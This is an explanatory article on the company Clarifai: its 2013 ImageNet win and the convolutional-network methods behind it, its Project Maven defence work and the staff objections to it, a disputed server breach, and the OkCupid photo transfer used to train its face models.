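# Clarifai: its ImageNet 2013 win, its Project Maven work and the OkCupid photo lawsuit

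## How did Clarifai win ImageNet in 2013, and what did it sell afterwards?

Clarifai is an American company that sells software for recognising what photographs and videos show. Matthew Zeiler, a Canadian computer scientist, founded it in New York in 2013 as he finished his doctorate. Within weeks its programs won the image classification contest of the ImageNet challenge, the standard benchmark in the field. The company later sold image recognition to businesses and to the US government. Two disputes followed, one over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, and one over nearly three million photos from the dating site OkCupid.

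### Zeiler and the founding

Zeiler grew up in Beausejour, a farm town in Manitoba, and spent a year in pre-med before switching to engineering at the University of Toronto. He told Tyler Irving, who interviewed him for the university's engineering news site, that a video of a flickering flame drew him to AI: a neural network had generated every pixel of it. Zeiler then wrote his undergraduate thesis under Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks. (It was about pigeons. The task was to work out where a bird's feet were when its body hid them from the cameras on the ceiling.)

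Zeiler did a PhD at New York University under Rob Fergus from 2009 to 2013, in the same lab as the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. During the PhD he interned at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and left early because, he says, his models in New York were getting better results than Google's. Built In's *Meet the man who taught computers to see* (2016) adds that he turned down job offers from Google, Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg. Both accounts come from Zeiler himself.

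Zeiler then started building new models in his apartment, separate from the ones at the university, and these became Clarifai. In an interview with Katdare, *How Matthew Zeiler Created 'Clarifai'*, he dates the company's incorporation to "just weeks" before the ImageNet win. ImageNet (2013) opened its submission site on 11 November and posted the results three days later.

### The contest and the networks

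*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' own description of the contest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories such as "red fox" or "water bottle". The programs then had to label 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the main score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of the five was right. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph had only one official label but might show several things, such as a dog and a ball.

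By 2013 most entrants used convolutional networks. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network detects patterns in that grid by sliding filters, which are smaller grids of numbers, over it in successive layers. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark vertical edge. The filter then moves by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and the computer repeats the calculation. The sums form a feature map, a new grid that records where the pattern occurs in the picture.

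Next, the network sets negative values to zero. It then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, a step called pooling, which shrinks the map and makes exact position matter less. The following layer slides its own filters over these maps, and so responds to combinations of patterns. In the networks discussed here, five such layers lead into two more that mix all the values together, and a last step turns the output into 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets the numbers in the filters, so nobody designs them by hand. The computer compares the network's probabilities with the right label, works out how much each number in each filter contributed to the error, and adjusts that number slightly to reduce the error.

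Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had won in 2012 with a network of this kind. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used older methods.

### Looking inside the 2012 winner

Researchers had little idea why that network did so well and had to improve it by trial and error. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what the network's filters had learned. This is easy in the first layer, where the filters apply directly to pixels and can be printed as small pictures. In higher layers, filters apply to the outputs of other filters, so people can't interpret them by printing them.

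Their answer was a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers backwards. It learns nothing itself; it is a probe for a network that someone has already trained. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run a photograph through the network and pick one strong value in one feature map. Set every other value in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. Pooling throws away all but the largest value in each neighbourhood, so it has no exact inverse, but on the way up the program notes where each largest value sat. On the way down it puts the value back in that spot and leaves the rest empty.
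3. Set negative values to zero, as on the way up.
4. Apply the same filters in reverse, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally.
5. Repeat for each layer below, until the result is an image.

The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph, with the parts that triggered the chosen value standing out. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest responses of each feature map they examined. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer maps to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer map responded to nine image patches with nothing obvious in common, and the projections showed that it was detecting the grass in the background.

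A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the deconvnet is nearly a special case of a more general method. That method calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's response.

When Zeiler and Fergus used the probe on the 2012 architecture, they found faults in its first two layers. The first-layer filters had learned very fine and very broad patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the kind of false pattern that appears when a camera films a finely striped shirt. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride, because its 11-by-11-pixel filters moved four pixels at a time and so sampled the image too coarsely. They cut the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. They also kept a few first-layer filters from dominating the rest by scaling down any filter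 whose values grew past a set limit.

The revisions reduced the error moderately. On the 50,000 validation images, a single revised network had a top-5 error of 16.5%, compared with 18.2% for the 2012 design (18.1% when Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it). Averaging the outputs of several networks lowers the error further. On the test images, five revised networks reached 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for five of the old design. The paper's best figure, 14.8%, came from adding a sixth network with wider middle layers, so the new filters and stride do not account for all of the improvement.

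In another experiment, Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from the 2012 design and retrained what was left. Without two of the middle layers, the error rate rose from 18.1% to 22.1%, and without the two layers before the output, it rose to 22.4%. Without all four, it rose to 50.1%. They took this to mean that depth mattered more than any particular layer. Results from the 2014 contest supported their view, as the Oxford team that cut its error to 7.3% that year used networks of up to 19 layers.

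They also tested whether the network recognises an object or just its usual surroundings by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the dog's ball was still in view, the top guess became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the final label depended most on the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, but the paper shows only three photographs, too few to establish how often it does.

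### The 2013 results

Zeiler entered the 2013 contest twice, once with Fergus for New York University under the team name ZF, and once alone for Clarifai. Twenty-four teams took part. The organisers later calculated 99.9% confidence intervals for the leading entries by rescoring them on many random resamples of the test images. Since the dataset stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, results from those years are comparable.

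| Year | Entry | Outside training data | Top-5 error (%) | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton | no | 16.42 | 16.04–16.80 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | yes | 11.20 | 10.87–11.53 |
| 2013 | **Clarifai (official winner)** | no | 11.74 | 11.41–12.08 |
| 2013 | National University of Singapore | no | 12.95 | 12.60–13.30 |
| 2013 | ZF (New York University) | no | 13.51 | 13.14–13.87 |
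| 2013 | Andrew Howard | no | 13.55 | 13.20–13.91 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | no | 6.66 | 6.40–6.92 |

The usual error figure of 11.7% is right for the official contest, which was limited to the supplied training data. Clarifai's lead over Singapore was roughly 1,200 of the 100,000 test photographs, far more than chance would explain. Google's winning entry nearly halved the error a year later, and Clarifai is not among the teams that Russakovsky and colleagues list for 2014.

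ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists five submissions from Clarifai. The two with the lowest error rates (11.20% and 11.54%) each included a model trained on extra images. Two more averaged several networks trained on the official data (11.74% and 12.15%). The fifth was a single network, and its 12.54% error rate still beat every other team's best result, including those that combined many networks. Clarifai would therefore have won without averaging, though averaging widened its lead.

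It is harder to say why that single network was so good. The best single network in Zeiler and Fergus's paper had an error of about 16%. In their notes to ImageNet, the two teams described almost the same methods: random crops and mirror images to expand the training data, dropout (switching off random units during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples), and the deconvnet to guide the choice of architecture. Clarifai added that its network had 65 million parameters and trained for ten days on one graphics processor, but gave no filter sizes or layer widths. The deconvnet's visualisations clearly helped Zeiler choose a design, but the design in the paper is not the one that won.

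Ranked by team, Clarifai came first and Singapore second. Clarifai also holds the first five rows of the results table, but these are five attempts by one entrant, two of them with outside data. Two common descriptions of this result could easily be read as claiming five separate wins. Clarifai's *Matthew Zeiler*, an author page on the company blog, states that his research "produced the top 5 results", and Henry Stewart Conferences' *Matt Zeiler*, a speaker biography, describes him as "winning the top five places".

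The ZF team finished third in 2013, behind Clarifai and Singapore, despite the other claim, that a network called ZFNet won. The name comes from the initials of Zeiler and Fergus, and *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), a survey, uses it for the network in their paper, with the 7-by-7 filters and the stride of 2. The Clarifai and ZF entries are easy to confuse because Zeiler worked on both and the organisers cite the same paper for both.

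### Selling image recognition

The win brought in press, investors and customers, and Zeiler launched Clarifai's first product a little under a year after founding the company. It was an application programming interface (API) that let a customer's software send Clarifai an image and get back a list of labels, each with a confidence score. Customers paid by use beyond a free tier. The general model covered more than 11,000 concepts, including objects, moods and abstract ideas, and specialised models covered subjects such as food in more detail.

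In 2016 the company added custom training, which let customers teach the software their own categories. Zeiler told Katdare that the general model recognises food, the food model recognises pizza, and a custom model can pick out a Domino's pizza. He said this took seconds. An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus shows why that is plausible. They froze all the layers of their ImageNet network except the last and retrained only that one on Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 categories. With 60 training images per category, the network reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best earlier method, and six images per category were enough to beat that method. On the similar Caltech-101, the pretrained network reached 86.5%, compared with 46.5% for one trained from scratch. The advantage shrank when the new pictures looked less like ImageNet's. On PASCAL, a set of crowded everyday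 scenes, the pretrained network scored 3.2 points below the leading method.

Visual search, which arrived in the same release, uses the network without its labels. The values in an upper layer form a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images have similar embeddings. To find pictures that resemble a given one, the software computes its embedding and finds the closest stored embeddings. Upper layers suit this purpose because trivial differences between images affect them less. Zeiler and Fergus found that slightly shifting or enlarging a picture changed the first layer's values dramatically and the top layer's much less. Software can use the same technique to compare one person's face with another's.

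By October 2016, according to Built In, Clarifai had 33 employees in New York, and its customers included BuzzFeed, Unilever and the photography site 500px, which used the API to index its pictures. Zeiler said the company aimed to "understand every image and video to improve life" and had turned down work that did not fit this aim, though he would not say what that work was.

### The moderation model

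Clarifai also sold a content moderation model that flags images as "not safe for work" so that websites can remove pornography. The best-known criticism of it comes from Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who interned at the company as an engineering student and later became a prominent researcher on bias in AI. In Innovators Under 35's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* (2020), a profile for an MIT Technology Review award, she recalls that the model flagged photos of people of colour far more often than photos of white people.

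She traced this to the training data. Metz (2021) gives the same explanation in the New York Times article *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* Clarifai had taken its unsafe examples from pornography sites and its safe ones from stock photo services. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so dark skin became a clue that an image was unsafe. Training reinforces any feature that separates one group of pictures from the other, whether or not the engineers intended it, much as the feature map in Zeiler and Fergus's network had come to respond to grass.

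Raji says she told the company, which kept using the model. She also says her colleagues felt data was too hard to get for them to worry about its diversity. Both articles depend mainly on her account, and neither gives error rates, so the size of the disparity is unknown. The mechanism is well understood, though, and she was working on the model at the time. In the statement Metz quotes, Zeiler calls bias in facial recognition "an evolving and important topic" and says measuring it is an important step, but he does not mention the moderation model.

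### The business in 2025 and 2026

Image recognition is no longer central to the company's business. In May 2025, Clarifai (2025) announced an industry award for its compute orchestration product, software that decides which AI models run on which processors and when. In another press release that month, Clarifai described its offer as running any model, anywhere, at any scale, with techniques such as splitting one graphics processor among several jobs. But in May 2026 the menu on its website still listed computer vision, content moderation and government work.

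That same month much of the company's staff and newer technology went to Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud computing firm. Nebius (2026) announced on 12 May that it was hiring Clarifai's core engineering and research team, with Zeiler as its senior vice-president for research. It is also buying Clarifai's patents on inference (running trained models) and compute orchestration, and taking a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the technology. Neither side disclosed the price. Nebius is not buying the company itself. Its lawyers, in Paul, Weiss' *Nebius to License AI Technology, Welcome Core Team From Clarifai* (2026), describe a licence and a round of hiring, though SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai's compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) calls the deal an "acqui-hire".

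Clarifai therefore still exists, but without much of its team or its founder's full attention. Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), a post Zeiler signed as chief executive, says the agreement leaves out the brand, the older computer vision models, and everything connected with the company's US government and defence programmes. Neither the post nor Nebius's announcement names anyone to run them.

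## What did Clarifai do for Project Maven, and why did employees object?

In Clarifai's early years, some of its staff did not want to work for the military or for the pornography industry, where several companies wanted software to sort videos by sexual act. Three people who knew of the staff's discussions about this told Bloomberg that the company decided to avoid both, but Zeiler says he never ruled out military work. The Defense Department hired Clarifai for Project Maven in the summer of 2017, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*.

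### What Clarifai supplied

The Pentagon had started Maven that April. Its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch, and the first task was to apply computer vision to footage from the campaign against ISIS. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the founding memo defined the project very narrowly, around drone video. But in an extract from the book in Breaking Defense (2026), she describes Maven as a wider effort to make AI central to how America makes war, and writes that it "ostensibly" aimed to sort through footage.

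Clarifai worked on detecting objects in aerial images. The ImageNet contest had required labels for whole photographs, but an analyst watching drone video also needs to know where each object is. A detector draws a box around every object it finds and attaches a label, such as "vehicle" or "person", with a confidence score. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a Maven presentation illustrated the idea using a James Bond motorbike chase, with labels appearing over the motorbike, the baskets and the marketplace.

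Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon allocated $16 million to Maven for the 2018 fiscal year and $13.9 million for 2019. It also reported that Clarifai's contract was significantly larger than any of the company's commercial deals. Amy Liu, an employee who worked on the project and later sued the company, said the contract was worth $7 million for six months. Clarifai would not comment on the figure. If Liu is right, the contract equalled 44% of Maven's 2018 allocation, though some of the money may have come from the year before.

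Clarifai's sales were slow in 2017, according to someone who knew the company's finances, and a few customers provided most of its revenue. One former employee called the Maven contract a lifeline. Zeiler disputed that and described the contract as a tryout with the Defense Department. He thought defense work could grow faster than the company's commercial business.

About ten people at Clarifai worked on Project Maven. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, a 2019 report by NPR, describes them working at first in a windowless room with covered glass doors, while colleagues walked past and wondered what they were doing. Zeiler says the contract required secrecy.

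### Zeiler's defence and his staff's complaints

Wired revealed Clarifai's role on 12 June 2018. Zeiler had declined to confirm it to the magazine, but the next day he published a defence, Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He wrote that the company was contributing "to save the lives of soldiers and civilians alike", and that this fitted its mission of accelerating human progress. He added that Maven used the same version of Clarifai's technology that any developer or business could use, and that the work could also help with disaster response and search and rescue.

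The point about ordinary technology probably needs qualification. Clarifai's general model was trained on everyday photographs, and Zeiler's own experiments with Fergus had shown that a pretrained network loses much of its advantage on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Video shot from high overhead looks very different from everyday photographs. The size of the contract and the ten people who worked on it through holidays suggest that the team used the standard platform to train new models for the job, though Clarifai has not described the work in enough detail to be sure.

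Zeiler also wrote that the company had been open with its staff. It had told everyone about "a government initiative" once the initial contract was final, and had told each member of the project team what the work involved. Two employees no longer wanted to take part, and the company moved them to other projects.

Three former employees gave Bloomberg a different account. They said Zeiler at first did not fully explain the project even to people working directly on it, which happened with no other Clarifai contract. An employee on the project told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. A longer version of the same report, WJCT's *When Technology Can Be Used To Build Weapons*, explains that it was the same technology they had been building for other projects. Zeiler offered this fact as reassurance, but it also made it harder for his engineers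 to work out what they were doing. The two accounts do not completely contradict each other, since staff who heard about "a government initiative" may not have heard about drones.

Four former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler's lack of candour had damaged morale, undermined trust and made recruiting harder. At least two people left because they feared that military work would take over the rest of the business. The vice-presidents of product, engineering and research also left around this time, but Bloomberg does not link their departures to Maven. Nobody seems to know how many people objected. Opponents of the project told Bloomberg it was hard to say, and NPR found that many employees were comfortable with it. Sean Alger, whom Clarifai had hired in May 2018 to run its government business, said an internal poll had drawn a positive response but gave no figures.

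Later in 2018 Clarifai put its government work into a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, which had 11 staff, just over a tenth of Clarifai's workforce. Zeiler said staffing issues were one reason to let the subsidiary operate autonomously. He also said Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department.

### The security dispute

The Wired article *Startup Working on Contentious Pentagon AI Project Was Hacked* was mainly about Liu's lawsuit. She alleged that Clarifai had fired her for insisting that it report a hack to the Pentagon. SC Magazine identifies her as an Air Force captain, and other reports describe her as a former marketing executive at the company.

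Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* quotes from a redacted copy of the suit. Liu alleged that around 7 November 2017 Clarifai discovered an intrusion by someone in Russia or using a Russian internet address. According to the suit, staff "accidentally" (the suit's quotation marks) deleted a file from the server during the investigation, destroying some of the evidence. The company then let her choose between immediate dismissal and resignation with six weeks' pay if she agreed not to disclose the hack.

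According to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018), Wired also cited an internal incident report warning that the attack could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data. Two people told Wired that Clarifai did not tell the Pentagon about the attack for at least several weeks.

Zeiler described a less serious incident in his post. He wrote that an "untargeted bot" had reached an isolated research server, separate from the systems that customers used, and that an outside security firm had determined that it did not access any data, algorithms or code. He added that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure at all, and that the company had voluntarily notified its customers after a full assessment and told the relevant team at the Defense Department. Clarifai also maintained that it had dismissed Liu for lawful business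 reasons.

Both sides could be right about the damage, because an early incident report lists what an intruder might have reached, and a later investigation can find that the intruder took nothing. The security firm's report would help settle this, but only Clarifai's summary of it is public. Zeiler barely contests the delay. He says Clarifai notified customers "following a full assessment", which could easily take several weeks, and he gives no dates. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, quotes a federal rule that contractors must "rapidly report" cyber incidents affecting systems that hold protected defence information. Several weeks is hardly rapid, but the rule may not have applied if the server really was separate. The evidence for a Russian connection is weak, since even Liu acknowledges in the suit that someone may merely have routed traffic through Russia.

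The suit ended in a settlement, apparently within months, so no court decided which account was right. When Bloomberg asked Liu for an interview later in 2018, she declined, saying she had reached a settlement that forbade it.

### O'Sullivan's letter

Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in early 2017 and became its director of customer solutions. On the night of 16 January 2019, she sent Zeiler a letter on behalf of a group of concerned employees, and it also went to the whole staff. The longest published extracts are in *Class Action Complaint* (Stein, 2020), which opened a later lawsuit over face data. The plaintiff's lawyers chose these extracts, so they may not be representative, but other published quotations from the letter have the same tone.

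Most of her questions were about weapons and customers. She asked whether Clarifai would vet every military contract to keep its work out of autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human approval. She also asked whether it would sign the open letter against such weapons that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had backed. She wrote that some executives had said in private that building such weapons would be fine, and that new executives had indicated they would consider any project "if the price is right". She asked whether staff would learn who was buying their technology, and she wanted a promise never to sell face recognition to a totalitarian or otherwise oppressive government.

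O'Sullivan linked this to a "change in plan" for an ethics committee on the company's board, though it is unclear from the extracts what had changed. She also brought up the sources of the company's training data and errors in the face recognition software.

UNC Alumni quotes her asking whether any private company could know that nobody would combine its aerial object recognition with drones that make lethal decisions on their own. If a company can't know this, better policies for vetting contracts would not be enough.

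About a week later, Zeiler answered at a company-wide meeting. O'Sullivan told NPR that Zeiler had said the technology was likely to be used for weapons, "and autonomous weapons at that". Zeiler did not deny it. He told NPR that Clarifai would not be building missiles, but that he thought its technology "will make its way into autonomous weapons" through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors. He argued that countries such as China were already doing this and that the US needed to step up. O'Sullivan resigned the day after the meeting.

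Stein's complaint alleges more specifically that Zeiler announced at the meeting that Clarifai's *facial recognition* technology would be used for autonomous weapons. In the NPR report, neither Zeiler nor O'Sullivan mentions face recognition in this context. The complaint also places Zeiler's remark about missiles at the meeting, in almost the same words he used to NPR. He may have said it twice, or the lawyers may have taken it from the interview. The complaint cites no source for the passage.

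In the ACLU article *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), O'Sullivan writes that Zeiler announced he was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the government, which goes beyond predicting that others would use it that way. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2019) reports that he said Clarifai would likely provide technology for such weapons. His words to NPR are the firmest evidence because he gave them on the record. In the published accounts of the meeting, he answers only the question about weapons and says nothing about vetting contracts, oppressive governments or the ethics committee.

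### Does labelling drone footage contribute to autonomous weapons?

Zeiler and O'Sullivan made the same prediction but disagreed about whether it was a reason to stop. The prediction is open to question because Maven's first task was to label video for human analysts, which does not involve firing weapons.

An autonomous weapon of the kind O'Sullivan opposes has to find possible targets, choose one and attack it without a human approving the kill. Object detection does the first of these jobs. It works the same way whether its results go to an analyst's screen or to a program that steers a drone, so improving it for one use improves it for the other. O'Sullivan also explains that a military would want to switch from remote pilots to autonomous drones because a remote pilot depends on a video link, which an enemy can jam. A drone that recognises targets with its own software does not need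 the link.

She adds that a tech worker cannot tell which use a contract serves. Maven might just be "counting things", as the Pentagon maintained, or it might be a targeting system for autonomous drones. Others had made similar arguments when Google was working on Maven. The Future of Life Institute, in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*, argued that a company helping a military could not ensure that its AI would do no harm. Peter Asaro, in Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Quit in Protest Over Military Artificial Intelligence Program*, argued that Google's involvement would considerably speed the development of autonomous weapons, because their key components were still very hard to build.

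The best counterargument is that detection is too general for this to matter much. The same software can find survivors after a disaster, a use Alger liked to talk about. A weapon becomes autonomous when a government decides to let it attack without approval. Autonomous weapons also exist without this kind of software. O'Sullivan's own example, the Israeli Harop drone, homes in on radar signals, by her description.

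Zeiler also argued that better recognition makes strikes more accurate and so spares civilians. He told NPR that in many cases the target might be a bridge, or a weapons cache with nobody nearby. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist with serious ethical concerns about Maven, agreed that software could be more accurate than people, who miss things. But Zeiler gave no error rates, and accuracy spares civilians only if commanders don't use the saved time and money to strike more often. O'Sullivan expected them to strike more often, because drones make killing cheaper for governments.

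O'Sullivan described Pentagon policy at the time as requiring a human in the loop for every kill decision, but with a loophole. The wording NPR quotes is looser, requiring that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This permits autonomous weapons, and a commander who decides when and where to launch one could arguably meet the standard without approving each target.

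Events since then support O'Sullivan more clearly on targeting than on autonomy. According to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, the military has used capabilities developed under Maven to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. This is good evidence that labelling footage feeds into decisions about what to strike. Operators are generally supposed to verify the targets, but Toh and Ayoub warn that they may defer too readily to the software, which would make human approval a weaker check than it appears. ECS, Maven's main contractor since the start, also advertises a fully autonomous prototype of the MQ-9 drone with an AI pilot, but it does not connect that aircraft with Maven's detection software or with Clarifai, and flying a drone is a different task from choosing its targets. Zeiler himself predicted that Clarifai's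 models would end up in a weapon that strikes by itself, but this is still a prediction.

### Google's withdrawal

Google also worked on Maven, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after several thousand employees signed a petition and some resigned. It then published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Google could easily give up a contract of this size, but for Clarifai it was bigger than any commercial deal. Clarifai also had only about a hundred employees, so its objectors could not gather thousands of signatures. Alger even saw an advantage in the revolt, telling Bloomberg that Google was one of his largest competitors and that its withdrawal could only improve his chances.

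*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025 and has since agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, but management did not back down. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs for weakening employees' bargaining power, and also blames Google's closure of many internal mailing lists that staff used to organise.

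### Maven and Clarifai since 2018

Maven is now a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget. It has expanded beyond drone video to include phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors. Toh and Ayoub describe its main product, the Maven Smart System, as a platform that combines these sources and helps soldiers choose potential targets. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029. All US military commands now use it, according to The Wire China. Lawfare cites reports that Maven's software supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026.

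Clarifai stayed with Maven, or at least on its contracts, after O'Sullivan left. *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021) traced the project's suppliers through federal subcontract data. Poulson's slides, *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (2022), list Clarifai under two contracts that the Pentagon awarded to ECS between September 2018 and February 2020. Under one, KUBERA, Clarifai was to supply "facial recognition capabilities". This makes Stein's version of the meeting a little more plausible, but it does not confirm what Zeiler told his staff or establish how the military used the software.

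The other contract, PAVEMENT, covered satellite images, captured enemy material and sound recognition, but Poulson's slides do not show Clarifai's share. The contract's public record has since been deleted. Poulson put the contract's value at $142 million in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* and reported that a defence official justified the deletion on national security grounds.

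In a press release, Clarifai says the services it provides to the Defense Department include object detection and tracking, geolocation, face recognition and face clustering (grouping pictures of the same person), using both still images and video. In 2021 the Army agreed to test Clarifai's tool for labelling training data, according to Defense Advancement's *Clarifai Signs Agreement for Large-scale Data Labeling* (2021). InKnowVation's *Region Reduction* lists a Clarifai contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency from 2022 to 2023 to help work out where a picture was taken, using the terrain and other context.

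The most recent contracts are for work similar to the original Maven task. Clarifai (2025) announced in April that the Air Force Research Laboratory had hired it to automate object labelling in full-motion video. In March 2026 the laboratory placed another order, for AI to help analysts interpret imagery. HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026) lists the order's value as up to $1,249,676 and its end date as December 2027, well after Clarifai's core engineers left for Nebius.

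## How did OkCupid photos end up in Clarifai's face models?

Clarifai's military work mostly involved finding objects, but the company also sold software that analyses faces. Training such software takes a large collection of photographs of people. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US federal ban on deceptive business practices, Clarifai got nearly three million such photographs in 2014 from the dating site OkCupid, which had promised its users not to share their data this way.

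### What the face models do

Face detection finds the faces in a picture. Face recognition identifies a face by comparing it with faces already on file. Demographic estimation guesses a person's age, sex and race, even if that person is in no database. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai's website offered both recognition and demographic analysis. Software has to detect a face before it can do either.

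Engineers can train a demographic model much as Zeiler trained his ImageNet networks, with photographs and a correct label for each. Recognition is harder because customers want to match people who weren't in the training photos, so the network can't rely on a fixed list of categories. Instead, it learns to turn any face into a face template, an embedding that should be similar for two photos of the same person.

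Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user, sued Clarifai in 2020 under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Stein's complaint describes how companies typically train a network to make face templates. The computer takes three photographs at a time: an "anchor", a second picture of the same person, and a picture of someone else. It then adjusts the network to bring the first two templates closer together and push the third away.

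Real templates contain a hundred numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that early in training the network gives the anchor the template (1, 2), the same woman's second photo (4, 6) and a stranger's photo (1, 5). The woman's two templates are 5 units apart, while the stranger's is only 3 from the anchor, so the software would match the wrong person. A common way to score the mistake is:

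penalty = distance to same person − distance to stranger + margin (or zero, if the result is negative)

With a margin of 1, the penalty is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. The computer changes the network's filters slightly to reduce it, then moves on to other photographs. Suppose that after many rounds the same three pictures have the templates (1, 2), (1, 4) and (5, 5). The distances are now 2 and 5, and 2 − 5 + 1 is negative, so the penalty is zero and this triplet no longer changes the filters. Because of the margin, the penalty reaches zero only when the other person's photo is at least 1 farther away than the same person's photo.

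This is why the method needs so many varied faces. A network soon learns to tell a young man from an old woman. After that, it improves mainly by comparing people who look alike, and a large collection is more likely to contain such people. The two pictures of the same person should also differ in lighting, angle and hairstyle, or the network may learn to match shirts and backgrounds. If the collection has few dark-skinned people, the network gets little practice at telling them apart.

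Stein's complaint does not document Clarifai's own training method, which may have been different.

### Errors on dark skin and doubtful sources

Liz O'Sullivan, who managed Clarifai's face database according to Stein's complaint, discussed both accuracy and data sources in her January 2019 letter. She wrote that the company "very nearly went live" with a version of its face recognition software that made 10% more errors on people with dark skin. She argued that if Clarifai had sold it to a government for security purposes, dark-skinned people would have been more likely than others to be mistaken for criminals.

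The figure is hard to interpret without the error rate for everyone else. If the software got 5% of light-skinned people wrong, 10% more errors could mean 5.5%, a small difference, or 15% if she meant percentage points. Her wording implies that someone caught the problem before release. That is better than what happened with the moderation model, which by Raji's account the company kept using after she had warned it. O'Sullivan still wanted Clarifai to promise that it would routinely check every algorithm for bias by race, age, gender and disability.

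She wrote that staff had been asked that month to download material from Insecam, a website that shows video from cameras whose owners have not consented. She also mentioned a few other sources that were "sketchy at best", and rumours that photos used to build the general model had been stolen from a stock photo site. The Insecam claim is the strongest of these because it concerns a request made to her own colleagues, though she does not say that anyone complied. The published extracts do not mention OkCupid.

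### The transfer of September 2014

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) gives the fullest account of the OkCupid transfer. The defendants are Humor Rainbow, which operates OkCupid, and Match Group Americas, an affiliate that provides its legal and other services. They neither admit nor deny the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

Match bought OkCupid in 2011. One of the site's four founders stayed as Humor Rainbow's president, and another left to run Match Group, LLC. The FTC alleges that all four founders had invested in Clarifai.

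In September 2014 Zeiler emailed Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders, to ask for the site's photos. In the email, which Reuters quotes from court documents, Zeiler wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and had just realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". According to the FTC, Humor Rainbow then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. Humor Rainbow's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange it. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no services in return. The two companies signed no formal agreement, and Humor Rainbow set no restrictions on what Clarifai could do with the data.

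Clarifai asked OkCupid for the data, and OkCupid said in 2019 that Clarifai had approached it first. Some reports get this wrong. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) states that Clarifai received the data "through a request rather than initiating the transfer", even though the same article quotes Zeiler's email.

Accounts also differ on who handed over the photos. Stein's complaint names a Chicago venture capital group that OkCupid's founders had launched, while the FTC names Humor Rainbow itself. The FTC's version is probably more reliable because it came six years later, after the agency had obtained some of Match's documents. The difference matters because OkCupid made the promise to users.

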